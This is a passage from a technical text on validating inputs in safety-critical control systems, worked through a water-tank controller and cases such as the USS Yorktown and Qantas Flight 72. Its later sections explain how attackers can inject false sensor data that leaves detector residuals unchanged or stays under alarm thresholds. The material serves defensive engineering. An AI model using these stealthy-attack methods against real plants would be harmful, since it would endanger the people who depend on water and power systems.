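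The rate of corruption is also an assumption unless the receiver enforces a limit on it. In the OPC Foundation's design for SIL 3, a receiver stops passing on process values if it detects a second error within 60 minutes of the last one. At one error an hour, the rate of undetected errors is at most 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, or 0.4% of the SIL 3 limit, however bad the network is.

All these figures concern accidental changes between sender and receiver. No checksum can detect a value that was wrong at its source, because the sender computes the checksum from that value. A level sensor stuck at 3.0 m would still send its false reading with a correct checksum.

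### Recognising the whole message before acting on any of it

A message that arrives intact and on time can still be in a format that the receiving program cannot handle. Programs often check the format piecemeal, reading each field and acting on it before checking the next. Suppose one message to the tank controller carries a new setpoint followed by a new limit on the valve opening. The program stores the setpoint, finds that the second field is cut off, and stops with an error. The controller now runs with the new setpoint and the old limit, a combination that nobody intended.

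Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others argued from about 2011 for a stricter approach, which they named language-theoretic security. They treat the set of valid messages as a formal language and define it with a grammar. A dedicated piece of code, called a recogniser, tests the whole message against the grammar, and the rest of the program receives the message only if it passes. Reviewers can then compare the recogniser with the grammar. When checks are scattered through a program, it can be very hard to establish which inputs the program accepts.

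If a message format is complicated enough, it is mathematically impossible to write a program that always decides correctly whether a message is valid. Simpler formats avoid this limit, but mistakes are still possible, especially where one field gives the length of another. The safest choice is a message of fixed length with every field in a fixed place.

DNP3, a protocol that electricity and water utilities use between control centres and remote stations, is much more complex. One message can contain many blocks, and the receiver must calculate the length of each from a header, for instance from the numbers of the first and last measuring point. This calculation can easily go wrong. If a header gives the range 0 to 65,535 and the program computes "last minus first plus one" in 16 bits, the count overflows to zero.

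In 2013 the engineers Adam Crain and Chris Sistrunk began publicising the results of sending deliberately malformed messages to DNP3 products. The messages could crash or hang software from many vendors. Some of the faults were in the control centre's software, so a malformed reply from one remote station could cut operators off from the others. Official US advisories attributed many of these faults to improper input validation.

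These findings are good evidence that experienced vendors make mistakes writing parsers for a complicated format, even a well-documented one. They are weaker evidence for the proposed remedy, because they don't show how many of the faults a separate recogniser would have prevented. Bratus, Patterson and Crain later helped build a DNP3 parser based on these principles, so the approach is at least feasible for this protocol.

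In plants with equipment from many makers, some devices deviate slightly from the standard, and a strict receiver will reject messages that a tolerant one would have interpreted correctly. This is a small problem for the tank's setpoint, because one owner controls both the sender and the receiver and can correct the sender.

### Units, ranges and values that are not numbers

The format check establishes which bytes hold the setpoint, but not whether the value makes sense. The unit comes first because a range has no meaning without one. A range check catches a wrong unit only if the resulting number falls outside the range. For a tank measured in metres, it would reject a setpoint of 400 entered in centimetres but accept 4.0 entered in feet, which is about 1.2 m, because 4.0 m is also an acceptable level. A unit code in the message lets the receiver catch both errors, provided the sender sets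 the code correctly.

Decimal numbers bring another trap. The usual computer format for them includes two infinities and a value called not-a-number, which results from calculations such as zero divided by zero. Every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with not-a-number comes out false, so two range checks that look equivalent behave differently:

```
if setpoint > 4.5: reject()            # lets not-a-number through
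if not (setpoint <= 4.5): reject()     # stops it
```

The second line accepts only what the program can confirm. If not-a-number gets into the valve program, it spreads, because almost every calculation that uses it produces it again. A tank level of not-a-number would pass through lines 5 and 6 to the valve command, and the effect would depend on how the valve's software converts it. Line 8 would also store not-a-number, and if a technician set the maintenance flag at that moment, the stored value would stay in use until the flag was off. Infinity fails a check against an upper limit but passes one that tests only for a minimum. Sending the level or the setpoint as a whole number of millimetres keeps both values out of the message, though a later division can still produce them.

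The range for a command or setpoint should contain the values that are allowed, while the range for a measurement should contain the values that are possible. If the tank's controller rejected every level above 4.5 m because the water is not supposed to stand that high, it would discard the readings that warn of an overflow.

Robyn Lutz drew a similar distinction in a 1993 study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft software, which Colyer summarises in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. She recommended models that predict the range of possible values rather than allowable values. She studied errors found during integration and system testing, of which 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo counted as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

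Functions that existed but behaved incorrectly accounted for 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. In another category, the software left out a necessary operation, often an adequate reasonableness check on data entering a module. A third category consisted mostly of wrong values in a condition or limit, and 73% of the faults in this category were safety-related. A range check with the wrong limits can therefore be as dangerous as no check.

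Lutz also found that missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that came from a failure to recognise what the software had to do. A programmer who leaves out a range check may therefore be following the specification, as with the Mars Polar Lander's landing-leg signals. She recommended writing input checks, overflow protection and signal limits into the requirements. The study covers only two spacecraft and counts errors found in testing, so it is better evidence of where such errors come from than of how many accidents the checks would prevent.

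### Missing, zero and unknown

Some software stores a zero when it has no value. If the tank's level sensor loses power and the software records its level as zero, the controller treats the tank as empty and opens the inlet fully, whatever the actual water level. Zero is a possible level, so a range check cannot catch this.

"Missing" and "unknown" also need separate codes so that the controller can choose the right response. A missing value means nothing arrived or the field was empty, and the next message may well supply it. An unknown value means the source is working but can't determine the answer, for instance because a technician has lifted the level sensor out of the water. In that case the next message won't help, and somebody has to attend to the sensor.

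A separate status field is better than a special number such as 9999 in the value field, because some code will eventually use the special number in a calculation. The OPC Foundation specifies a qualifier bit that shows whether a value is valid. Without it, the binary zeros that a receiver substitutes for values after a communication failure would look like measurements. The status field needs more than two values to distinguish "missing" from "unknown", and zero should not mean "valid", because blank memory is full of zeros. To guard against blank messages, the OPC Foundation also specifies that the receiver ignores any message in which every field is zero, and that a checksum calculated as zero is changed to one.

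On 21 September 1997, a zero in a data field left the US Navy cruiser *Yorktown* without propulsion off the coast of Virginia for about two and three-quarter hours. According to the Navy's account in Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998), the ship's monitoring system did not show that a fuel valve was closed, and a petty officer calibrating the valve entered a zero into the database. An admiral's memo, cited in Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998), attributes the loss of propulsion to computers that could not divide by zero. The database overflowed, and all the network consoles and remote terminals crashed.

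A network engineer outside the Navy suggested that the zero may have stood for a closed valve. That would explain the mistake, because zero is a valid valve position but can't be used as a divisor. Neither account explains how a failed division overflowed a database, which remains unclear.

Other parts of the story are disputed. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer with the Atlantic Fleet, said that the ship had to be towed in and took two days to repair, which the fleet denied. He blamed Windows NT, but the Navy and the control system's supplier did not. In either case, the program accepted a value it could not process. More usefully, DiGiorgio observed that one bad value disabled all the computers because they shared it and little isolated them from one another.

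The check was missing because the project deliberately left out the data-field safeguards of production systems until the installation was complete, according to the ship's former commanding officer in Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998). The supplier fitted the system in eight months instead of the usual three years or so. It said its newer versions would have stopped the zero, which is plausible, though the supplier had an interest in saying so. A Navy assessment in March 1997 had found no major deficiencies.

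Afterwards, the Navy trained the system's managers to bypass a bad field and change the value. This training shortens a repeat of the failure but does not prevent one. NASA recorded a lesson from the Space Shuttle against such remedies, because crews already have many procedures to remember and software can follow a simple rule more reliably. For the *Yorktown*, that rule was to refuse a zero in any field the program divides by. If the field holds a decimal number, the rule should also exclude very small values, since dividing by 0.000001 can do nearly as much harm.

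### Relations between fields and the operating mode

Values that pass separate checks can still be unsafe together, like the setpoint of 4.5 m and the forecast of 0.008 m³/s that jointly overflow the tank. Paired signals are easy to check because some combinations are physically impossible. If an inlet valve has one switch for "fully open" and another for "fully closed", and both are on at once, at least one is wrong. Dark Reading's *New Top 20 Secure-Coding List Positions PLCs as Plant 'Bodyguards'* lists "Validate and alert for paired inputs / outputs" among twenty coding practices for industrial controllers.

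The last check concerns the system's state. NASA's design principle on invalid data requires software to check both a command's format and whether the command is valid in the system's current state, if possible at both the sender and the receiver. Measurements also need to be checked against the system's state, because a unit may send sensor data before its subsystem has power, and these meaningless values can fall within the normal range.

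In 1975, someone accidentally started an emergency sequence on a Viking spacecraft that was still on the launch pad. The sequence enabled the thrusters, which wasted a significant amount of gas compensating for the Earth's rotation, a real motion that the spacecraft should have reacted to only in flight. In another of NASA's cases, from 1997, a commercial satellite went into a severe spin because a gyro sensitivity setting was incompatible with a thruster test. The command system had no software check for such constraints.

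Whenever the mode changes, the program has to repeat the mode check on the values it already holds, because a setpoint that was safe when accepted may no longer be safe. While the tank's maintenance flag is set, any setpoint above the stored level keeps the inlet open. Suppose the controller accepts a setpoint of 4.5 m, and a minute later a technician sets the flag with the water at 3.0 m. With no forecast and no outflow, the tank overflows about nine minutes later. A check on incoming messages would not prevent this, because no new message has arrived.

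### Checks inside the controller

If these checks run only in the operator's screen, they protect the tank only from values entered there. A second screen, a maintenance laptop or an intruder on the network can write to the controller directly. Checks in the operator's screen do have two advantages: they are easy to program, and they show the operator at once what is wrong.

A programmable logic controller (PLC), a type of industrial computer, would typically run the tank. Peterson (2021), in *Its Out Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices*, describes how Sarah Fluchs and Vivek Ponnada led about 70 contributors in writing the twenty practices for engineers who program PLCs. Practice 8 covers values entered on the operator's screen. According to Instrumentation Tools' *#8 PLC Best Practices*, the screen should restrict entries to the valid range, and the PLC should cross-check them so that it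 can block or report any outside that range. The checks cover data types as well as limits.

Peterson writes that practice 8 would certainly have prevented the attack at Oldsmar, a town in Florida where in 2021 the setpoint for lye in the drinking water rose to more than a hundred times its normal value. A former city manager later blamed an employee's mistake instead of an intruder, but a range check in the controller would have rejected the value in either case. Range checks cannot stop every attack, because an intruder who knows the limits can choose a harmful value just inside them, and one who can reprogram the PLC can remove the check.

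Practice 10 in PLC Security's *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021) is to assign separate blocks of the controller's memory to reading, writing and validating. In the tank example, the operator's screen would write the setpoint into a block that the valve logic never reads. A checking routine would copy the value to memory that no outside device can write to, test the copy, and pass it to line 6. If the routine tested the original and line 6 then read the original again, another device could change the value between the test and the read.

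The same caution applies to timers and counters, which programmers can easily forget because they don't look like process values. Wypior, in *The Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices. Part 7*, advises against letting an operator's screen write to them directly and recommends that the PLC check that any preset is reasonable. Suppose a timer shuts the tank's inlet after a maximum filling time as a last protection against overflow. The inlet can fill the empty tank to the rim in 5.0 / 0.005 = 1,000 seconds, so anyone who can set the timer to an hour from the screen can disable this protection.

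### The rule for the tank's setpoint message

Every five seconds, the valve program sends the operator's screen a request with a new running number. The screen answers with a message of exactly 19 bytes:

| Bytes | Field | Accepted content |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Sender | 12, the operator's screen |
| 3–4 | Receiver | 3, this valve program |
| 5–8 | Running number | The number in the latest request |
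| 9 | Message type | 1, setpoint |
| 10 | Status | 1, new value; 2, no new entry; 3, unknown |
| 11 | Unit | 1, millimetres |
| 12–13 | New setpoint | Whole number from 500 to 4,500 |
| 14–15 | Old setpoint | The setpoint now in force |
| 16–19 | Checksum | The result computed from bytes 1–15 |

The program copies the message into protected memory and compares its length with 19 before it reads any field. It then applies these steps and rejects the message at the first failure:

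1. The sender is 12 and the receiver is 3.
2. The checksum matches.
3. The running number is that of the latest request, no earlier reply has used it, and the reply arrived within three seconds by the program's own clock.
4. The message type is 1, the status is 1, 2 or 3, and the unit is 1.
5. If the status is 2 or 3, the message carries no setpoint. The program leaves the present one in force and skips the remaining steps.
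6. The new setpoint is at least 500 and at most 4,500.
7. The old setpoint in the message equals the one in force.
8. If the maintenance flag is on, the new setpoint is no higher than the last measured level.

The program waits until then to divide the new setpoint by 1,000 and pass it to line 6 in metres. Whenever the flag comes on, the program repeats the test in step 8 on the setpoint in force.

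Step 7 catches an outdated decision in a new message. The running number shows when the screen replied, but a frozen screen could combine a fresh number with a value the operator typed an hour ago. If somebody has changed the setpoint since then, the old value no longer matches. The lower limit of 500 mm in step 6 rejects a zero from blank memory, and the tank doesn't need a setpoint that low anyway.

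The rule rests on two assumptions about the rest of the system. The first is that line 6 works without the forecast. If line 6 uses the forecast, the inflow stops at a level, in metres, equal to the setpoint plus 100 times the forecast, and step 6 also has to keep that level safely below 5.0 m. The second is that the network connection authenticates the operator's screen with a secret key, since an intruder could compute everything else in the message.

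A mistyped setpoint that lies within the limits will pass all eight steps. The program can catch some of these errors by sending the accepted value back to the screen and waiting for the operator to confirm it before the setpoint takes effect. The screen should display the value the controller returned, not a stored copy of what the operator typed, because the stored copy doesn't show what the controller received.

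## Checking sensor readings against each other and against physics

A level sensor stuck at 3.0 m can pass every step of an acceptance rule. The controller can detect the false reading only by comparing it with the sensor's earlier readings, other sensors' readings, or a calculation of the expected water level. Engineers call this comparison a plausibility check.

### Rate limits

The simplest check is to compare each reading with the previous one. The water in the tank can rise by at most 5 mm in a second, so a reading 300 mm higher than the one a second earlier is false. The allowed change must grow with the time since the last accepted reading. After ten seconds without one, the water may have risen by 50 mm, and a program that still allows only 5 mm would reject a true reading.

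A rate limit can also make the program reject correct readings after a false one. Suppose the first reading at startup is 2.0 m when the water is actually at the 4.0 m setpoint. The correct readings that follow imply an impossible jump of 2 m, so the program rejects them. The controller keeps acting on the false low reading and holds the inlet almost fully open, and the water reaches the rim in about three and a half minutes. A second source therefore needs to confirm the first reading after a startup or a gap in the readings.

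The stuck sensor passes this check too, because a reading that never moves can't move too fast.

### Median selection

With three level sensors, the controller can use the median, or middle, reading. If two of the sensors are right, the median stays within the range of their readings, whatever the third one sends. Suppose the water is at 4.0 m, two sensors read 4.01 m and 4.02 m, and the third is stuck at 3.00 m. The median is 4.01 m. The average would be 3.68 m, which is low enough to keep the inlet partly open.

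The guarantee covers one faulty sensor in three or, more generally, f faulty sensors in 2f + 1. It fails when two of three sensors go wrong together, because the correct reading then looks like the outlier. Three sensors in the same measuring pipe will all misread if sludge blocks the pipe. Mounting them far apart reduces that risk, but then they may disagree even when all three work, a problem Airbus had to deal with on the A330.

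### Qantas Flight 72

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, so the A330's flight control computers push the nose down when they detect a high angle. Software that acts on a single angle-of-attack sensor, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, has nothing to compare the reading with. The A330 has three sensors, each feeding its own air data unit.

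On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 ft between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send false values in short bursts, or spikes. Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed within three minutes. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, reconstructs how one faulty unit out of three could cause the pitch-downs.

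The unit sent each measurement as a 32-bit word containing a label, a value, a status code and a parity bit (a very simple checksum). The ATSB concluded that the false values probably arose when the unit's processor combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. The first angle-of-attack spike fits this explanation. At 37,000 ft, the two highest bits set in the altitude word stand for 32,768 ft and 4,096 ft. In an angle-of-attack word, the same two bits stand for 45° and 5.625°, and the flight recorder shows a spike of 50.625°. The match was much stronger for the Mach number, where 88% of the spikes corresponded exactly to the altitude at that moment.

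The status code marked the false angles as valid. The parity bit couldn't expose them either, because the unit calculated it after the processor had assembled the data word. The investigators never determined what triggered the fault, although they could not rule out a high-energy particle striking a chip.

**The filter.** For most measurements, the flight control computers used the median of the three units. They made an exception for the angle of attack because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be off by a similar amount, and the median would follow them. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared all three with the median only to find faults. They ran these steps 25 times a second:

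1. If a sensor differed from the median by more than a set threshold for longer than one second, reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 exceeded its threshold even briefly, ignore both current readings and keep using the last valid value for 1.2 seconds.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, take the average of the current readings of sensors 1 and 2 once, without a rate limit and without first comparing them with the median.
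4. Return to the normal average, with a limit on how fast it may change.

This filter handled a single spike, a sudden lasting shift and a slow drift. It failed if a first spike lasted less than a second and another was present exactly when the 1.2-second waiting period ended. The first spike started that period, and step 3 accepted the second as a valid reading. With sensor 1 at 50.6° and sensor 2 at the true 2.3°, the computers used an angle of about 26°.

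The rate limit in step 4 was meant to slow a false jump, but because the false value was already in use, it slowed the return to the true one. In Airbus's simulation, a second spike that lasted 0.4 seconds beyond the waiting period reproduced the recorded elevator movement. The computers kept pushing the nose down for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's control stick had no effect on the pitch.

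On a test flight in December 1991, an earlier version of the filter rejected the correct left-hand sensor because both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong. Airbus corrected this by redesigning the filter with a waiting period of 1.2 seconds, which it chose as the longest time the aircraft could safely use an old value during a manoeuvre. To keep within that limit, step 3 required a fresh reading before another waiting period could begin.

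The safety assessment of the new filter considered spikes and concluded that no failure of a single unit could make the filter fail. The unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as a possible failure. In service, the filter failed once in more than 28 million flight hours. The same unit had sent spikes for half an hour on a 2006 flight without disturbing the aircraft's path.

Each computer had two channels with software written by different teams, but this duplication didn't help because both teams worked from the same flawed specification. The channels briefly disagreed because they sampled the sensors at slightly different times, so the first computer handed control of the elevators to another, which ran the same filter and commanded the second pitch-down.

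In its redesign, Airbus kept the average of sensors 1 and 2 but removed the waiting period. The new software has more checks on whether the three values agree, and it also checks each one for oscillation. If it finds a problem with a value, it rejects the air data from that value's unit for the rest of the flight. According to the ATSB, a range check, a rate limit on each of the three inputs, or a comparison between the angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch would also have prevented the failure or reduced its effect. More generally, the investigators advise examining how an algorithm treats different inputs in every mode, especially when it changes modes. For a tank program that keeps the old level for a few seconds after a suspicious reading, this means checking the first reading after the pause as strictly as any other.

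### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Checking the angle of attack against the pitch uses a relation between two different quantities. The tank has a relation of this kind as well, because the change in level has to match the water flowing in and out. If y is the reported level, T the time between readings, A the cross-section, and q_in and q_out the flows, the predicted level at reading k is

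ŷ_k = y_{k−1} + T · (q_in − q_out) / A.

The residual is the reported value minus the predicted one:

r_k = y_k − ŷ_k.

Suppose the outlet is shut and the inlet meter shows 0.01 m³/s. The level should rise at 0.01 / 4 = 0.0025 m/s, or 2.5 mm/s, but the sensor reports a rise of 4 mm/s. The rate limit of 5 mm/s accepts all of these readings. The residual of 1.5 mm each second is also too small to stand out in a single reading and becomes noticeable only if it persists.

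A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the residuals:

S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + r_k − b), with S_0 = 0.

The program raises an alarm when S_k reaches a threshold τ. At each step, the residual can exceed zero by up to the allowance b without adding to the sum, which absorbs small permanent errors, such as a flow meter that reads slightly low. Taking the maximum with zero stops the sum from going negative, so a long period of low residuals can't hide a later fault.

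With one reading a second, an allowance of 0.5 mm and a threshold of 50 mm, the sum grows by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 mm each second. The alarm comes after 50 seconds, when the reported level is 50 × 1.5 = 75 mm too high. For any constant residual d above the allowance,

delay = τ / (d − b) seconds, error at the alarm = d · τ / (d − b).

If a reading drifts by 0.6 mm/s, the alarm takes 500 seconds to go off, and by then the reading is off by 300 mm. A drift of 0.5 mm/s or less never triggers the alarm.

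In the example, the sensor reads too high, which closes the inlet early and doesn't cause an overflow. A reading that is too low can cause one, so the program runs a second sum with the sign of the residual reversed. If the sensor is stuck at 3.0 m while the water rises at 2.5 mm/s, the second sum grows at 2 mm/s and reaches 50 mm after 25 seconds, when the reading is 62.5 mm too low. This is the first check in the tank program that detects the stuck sensor.

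*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a version for several sensors. It replaces r_k with r_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ r_k, the squared residuals scaled by their covariance Σ in normal operation. This value grows with an error in either direction, so one sum covers both. The allowance must exceed the value's average in normal operation, which equals the number of sensors. Otherwise, the sum will climb to the threshold without any fault.

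An alarm shows that the instruments disagree, but not which one is wrong. If the reported level rises at 4 mm/s against a predicted 2.5 mm/s, the level sensor may be reading high, or the flow meter may be reading low and the tank is filling at 4 mm/s.

The prediction also needs the outflow, and the tank has no outlet meter. If the level reading stays constant while the inlet is open, either the sensor is stuck or customers are drawing water as fast as it flows in. The check needs an outlet meter in the safety domain to tell these cases apart. The demand forecast can't replace the meter, because a false forecast of 0.01 m³/s would make a stuck level sensor's reading seem correct.

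### False alarms and delay

Real residuals are never exactly zero. Waves disturb the level sensor and turbulence disturbs the flow meter. Suppose that noise adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation σ of 2 mm to each second's residual. Even without a fault, the sum will now occasionally wander up to the threshold. A standard approximation from sequential statistics gives the average number of readings between false alarms for one sum:

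N ≈ (eˣ − x − 1) · σ² / (2b²), where x = 2b · (τ + 1.17σ) / σ².

These are the values for the tank at different thresholds, with the allowance fixed at 0.5 mm. The last two columns are for the false reading that rises at 4 mm/s and omit the small effect of noise on the delay.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Delay | Error at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 35 minutes | 20 s | 30 mm |
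| 30 mm | 7 hours | 30 s | 45 mm |
| 50 mm | 44 days | 50 s | 75 mm |
| 70 mm | 18 years | 70 s | 105 mm |

The delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. The cumulative sum therefore works well at moderate noise, where 20 seconds of extra delay reduces false alarms from about one every six weeks to one every 18 years. But if the noise doubles to 4 mm, the 50 mm threshold gives a false alarm about every 14 minutes. Running two sums, one for each direction, roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

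The formula assumes that successive errors are independent, but in a real tank they often aren't. A wave that lifts one reading makes the next change in level look too small, so these errors partly cancel. A flow meter that reads low produces the same error every second, so its errors add up. The allowance of 0.5 mm/s covers a constant flow error of 0.002 m³/s, or 10% of the inlet's maximum. A larger constant error makes false alarms certain. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for choosing the threshold from the system's dynamics, its noise, and the desired false-alarm rate. An engineer should still test the resulting threshold on weeks of recorded plant data, because the procedure relies on a statistical model of the noise.

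### False data that leaves the residual unchanged

An accidental fault usually makes sensor readings disagree, but an attacker who controls several sensors can keep the readings consistent. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) worked out exactly when this is possible.

The control centre of a power grid has many more meter readings than unknowns. It uses the surplus to calculate the state of the grid, such as the voltage angles at its nodes, and to find bad readings. Let z be the list of m readings, x the list of n unknowns and e the measurement errors. In the linear approximation that operators often use,

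z = Hx + e,

where H is a matrix determined by the layout and electrical properties of the lines. The best estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀW z,

where W gives accurate meters more weight. The residual is z − Hx̂, and the control centre assumes that there is bad data if its length exceeds a threshold.

Now an attacker adds a list of errors a to the readings, and chooses a = Hc for some c. The new estimate is

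x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀW Hc = x̂ + c,

because the matrices in front of c cancel. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The attack shifts the estimate by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes, but leaves the residual unchanged. The false readings correspond to a different state of the grid and fit the equations as well as the true readings do. Any threshold that accepts the true readings also accepts the false ones, so making the test stricter doesn't help.

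The tank shows the same thing on a small scale. Add an outlet meter, and express both flows as the speed at which they would raise or lower the level. Without noise, the rise v equals the inflow p minus the outflow q, so there are three readings (v, p, q) and two unknowns (p, q):

```
v = 1·p − 1·q
p = 1·p + 0·q
q = 0·p + 1·q
```

The coefficients on the right form H. Suppose the outlet is shut and the tank is filling at 2.5 mm/s, so the true readings are (2.5, 2.5, 0). The attacker chooses c = (0, 2.5), a false outflow of 2.5 mm/s, which makes Hc = (−2.5, 0, 2.5). The controller receives (0, 2.5, 2.5), which describes a tank with a steady level and customers drawing all the water that comes in. The residual is zero even though the water is still rising.

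This attack requires control of two instruments, the level sensor and the outlet meter. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard power-grid test networks of up to 300 nodes. In the largest, which has 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to control only ten meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen unknown. An attacker willing to accept any error at the weakest point needed four. An attacker using randomly picked meters needed between 30% and 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success.

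The attack is harder than it looks from these numbers, because the attacker has to know H, which power companies usually keep secret, and has to change the readings before the control centre uses them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but add that maps, satellite photographs and deception could reveal much of the grid's layout. They simulated only the linear model. If the control centre uses the full nonlinear equations, false data calculated from the linear ones will generally leave some residual, and a large enough injected error may be detected.

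### Protected meters and independent sensors

The same algebra shows which meters to protect. If an attacker can't change a meter, the corresponding entry of Hc must be zero, so each protected meter adds one equation on c. If n of these equations are independent, the only solution is c = 0 and no hidden error is possible. Ruling out hidden errors therefore takes at least n protected meters. On the tank, n is 2, and protecting the inlet meter and the level sensor is enough. The inlet meter forces the false inflow to zero, and the level sensor then forces the false outflow to zero. In the 300-node network, the operator would have to protect about 300 of the 1,122 meters, chosen so that their equations are independent.

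"Protected" here means that the attacker can't alter the reading anywhere between the water and the calculation. A locked cabinet around the level sensor achieves little if the reading crosses a network where anyone can change it. The network connection needs the same kind of secret-key authentication that the setpoint message already has.

For a single tank, an independent sensor is simpler. A float switch at 4.8 m, wired straight to the valve's controller, works on a different principle from the level sensor and doesn't use the network. If the switch closes while the level sensor reports 3.0 m, at least one of them is wrong, even if the other readings are consistent. The water rises at most 5 mm/s, so it will take at least another 40 seconds to reach the rim. The switch can't distinguish between levels below 4.8 m, so the flow balance is still needed.

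### Bounding the damage that stays hidden

An attacker who controls only the level sensor can't reduce the residual to zero, but can keep it just small enough to avoid an alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* calls this a zero-alarm attack and calculates its effect on the process. The useful measure of a check is therefore how much harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm.

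By definition, the cumulative sum is at least the total of all residuals so far minus b for each reading. As long as the sum stays below τ, the total error after t seconds is therefore less than τ + b·t, which for the tank is 50 mm plus 0.5 mm per second. The error takes at least 1,900 seconds, or about 32 minutes, to reach 1 m, at which point the water is at the rim when the sensor reads 4.0 m.

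A test that checks each residual separately needs a threshold of about 10 mm to keep false alarms to one in about 40 days with the same noise. An attacker can then report a constant 4.0 m while the inlet is fully open, because the residual is only 5 mm each second. The tank overflows in 200 seconds without an alarm. The cumulative sum has the same false alarm rate but gives staff nearly ten times as long to notice the problem, for instance on an inspection round.

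In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed comparing all detectors by plotting the greatest deviation an attacker can cause without being noticed (in metres, for a water level) against the expected time between false alarms. They plot one curve for a test of single readings and another for a test with memory, such as the cumulative sum. In a review of earlier work, they found that many published detection methods did not limit the damage from such attacks at all. In simulations and on industrial testbeds, they could limit it in several cases by combining and configuring the tests properly.

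Their plot only extends to 150 minutes between false alarms. That may be acceptable for an on-screen message, but hardly for a check that shuts down a plant. Longer intervals require looser thresholds. An engineer should calculate the permitted deviation at a false-alarm rate the plant can tolerate, and compare it with the distance to the hazard. For the tank, that distance is 1 m at a setpoint of 4.0 m and 0.5 m at a setpoint of 4.5 m.

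Checking the signs of the residuals can tighten the bound further. Noise makes them positive about as often as negative, whereas an attacker pushing the level in one direction produces mostly one sign. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds such a check to the usual thresholds. The attacker's best strategy is then to push as hard as the threshold allows on some readings and give the rest near-zero residuals of the opposite sign. If half the readings must have the opposite sign, the average push against a single-reading threshold falls by about half, which is a worthwhile gain but only slows the attack.

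### Detectors that learn normal behaviour

No equation as simple as the tank's flow balance describes a treatment plant with hundreds of pumps, filters and chemical doses, and a full physical model may cost more than the plant's owner will pay. A learned anomaly detector uses a model derived from data instead. Engineers record the plant in normal operation and train a program to predict each reading from the others and from the recent past. The difference between the reading and the prediction is again a residual, which a cumulative sum can process in the same way.

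Other learned detectors look for patterns in the residual itself. In one study in the archive of CPS-VO, an online research network for cyber-physical systems, researchers trained a program to recognise each sensor by its slightly different noise. They tested it on a water treatment testbed and a water distribution testbed, where it identified many sensors with an accuracy above 90%. It also detected zero-alarm attacks designed to get past statistical tests, because a forged reading of the right size may still have the wrong noise.

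That result shows that the noise contains usable information, but 90% is far below what an automatic shutdown requires. If one identification in twenty is wrong and the program makes one a minute, staff get three false alarms an hour. An attacker could probably also defeat the method by replaying noise recorded from the same sensor.

Published scores for learned detectors can mislead because a common scoring method counts an entire attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. If ten-minute attacks make up 12% of a recording and a detector flags 1% of all seconds at random, the chance that it flags at least one of an attack's 600 seconds is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%. This method would therefore credit it with detecting nearly every second of attack, and about 93% of the seconds counted as flagged would belong to an attack. In normal operation, the same detector would raise 36 false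 alarms an hour. Operators need to know the detection delay, the number of false alarms per day and how far the process deviates before the alarm, all of which are harder to inflate.

Unlike the flow balance, a learned detector depends on its training data. A detector trained from May to September may flag normal operation in its first winter as an attack. If the level sensor was already drifting when the data was recorded, the detector learns the drift as normal. Retraining on new data fixes the first problem, but an attacker who shifts the readings a little before each retraining can gradually get the detector to accept false ones.

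The limit that Liu and colleagues found also applies to learned detectors, because it doesn't depend on linear equations. If the false readings are exactly those the plant would produce in some other normal state, no program that receives only these readings can tell them from real ones, however much data it was trained on. For the tank, a learned detector without access to a protected meter or the float switch would accept false readings that show a steady level while customers draw water, just as the flow balance does. Its best use is to alert staff to faults that nobody wrote an equation for, while the float switch and the flow balance guard against the overflow.

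## Separating safety-critical functions from the rest of the system

The tank's float switch and flow balance can prevent an overflow only while the program that reads them keeps running. An unresponsive file server or a burst of network traffic can halt that program even if all the data it receives is correct. Input validation can't prevent this, so engineers also have to separate safety-critical functions from everything else that shares their memory, processor or network.

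### Three kinds of interference

The aim is freedom from interference, which means that a fault in a less critical part cannot cause a more critical part to fail. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, sorts interference between programs into three kinds:

| Interference | What one program does to another | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and execution | Blocks it, delays it or uses up its processor time | The program waits for a file server to save a note, and the next valve command never comes |
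| Memory | Overwrites its data or uses up its memory | A long note overwrites the setpoint |
| Exchange of information | Sends it corrupted, late or misdirected messages, or blocks its connection | Office traffic fills the network, and level readings arrive too late |

Black-channel checks detect most errors of the third kind, but they can't reopen a blocked connection.

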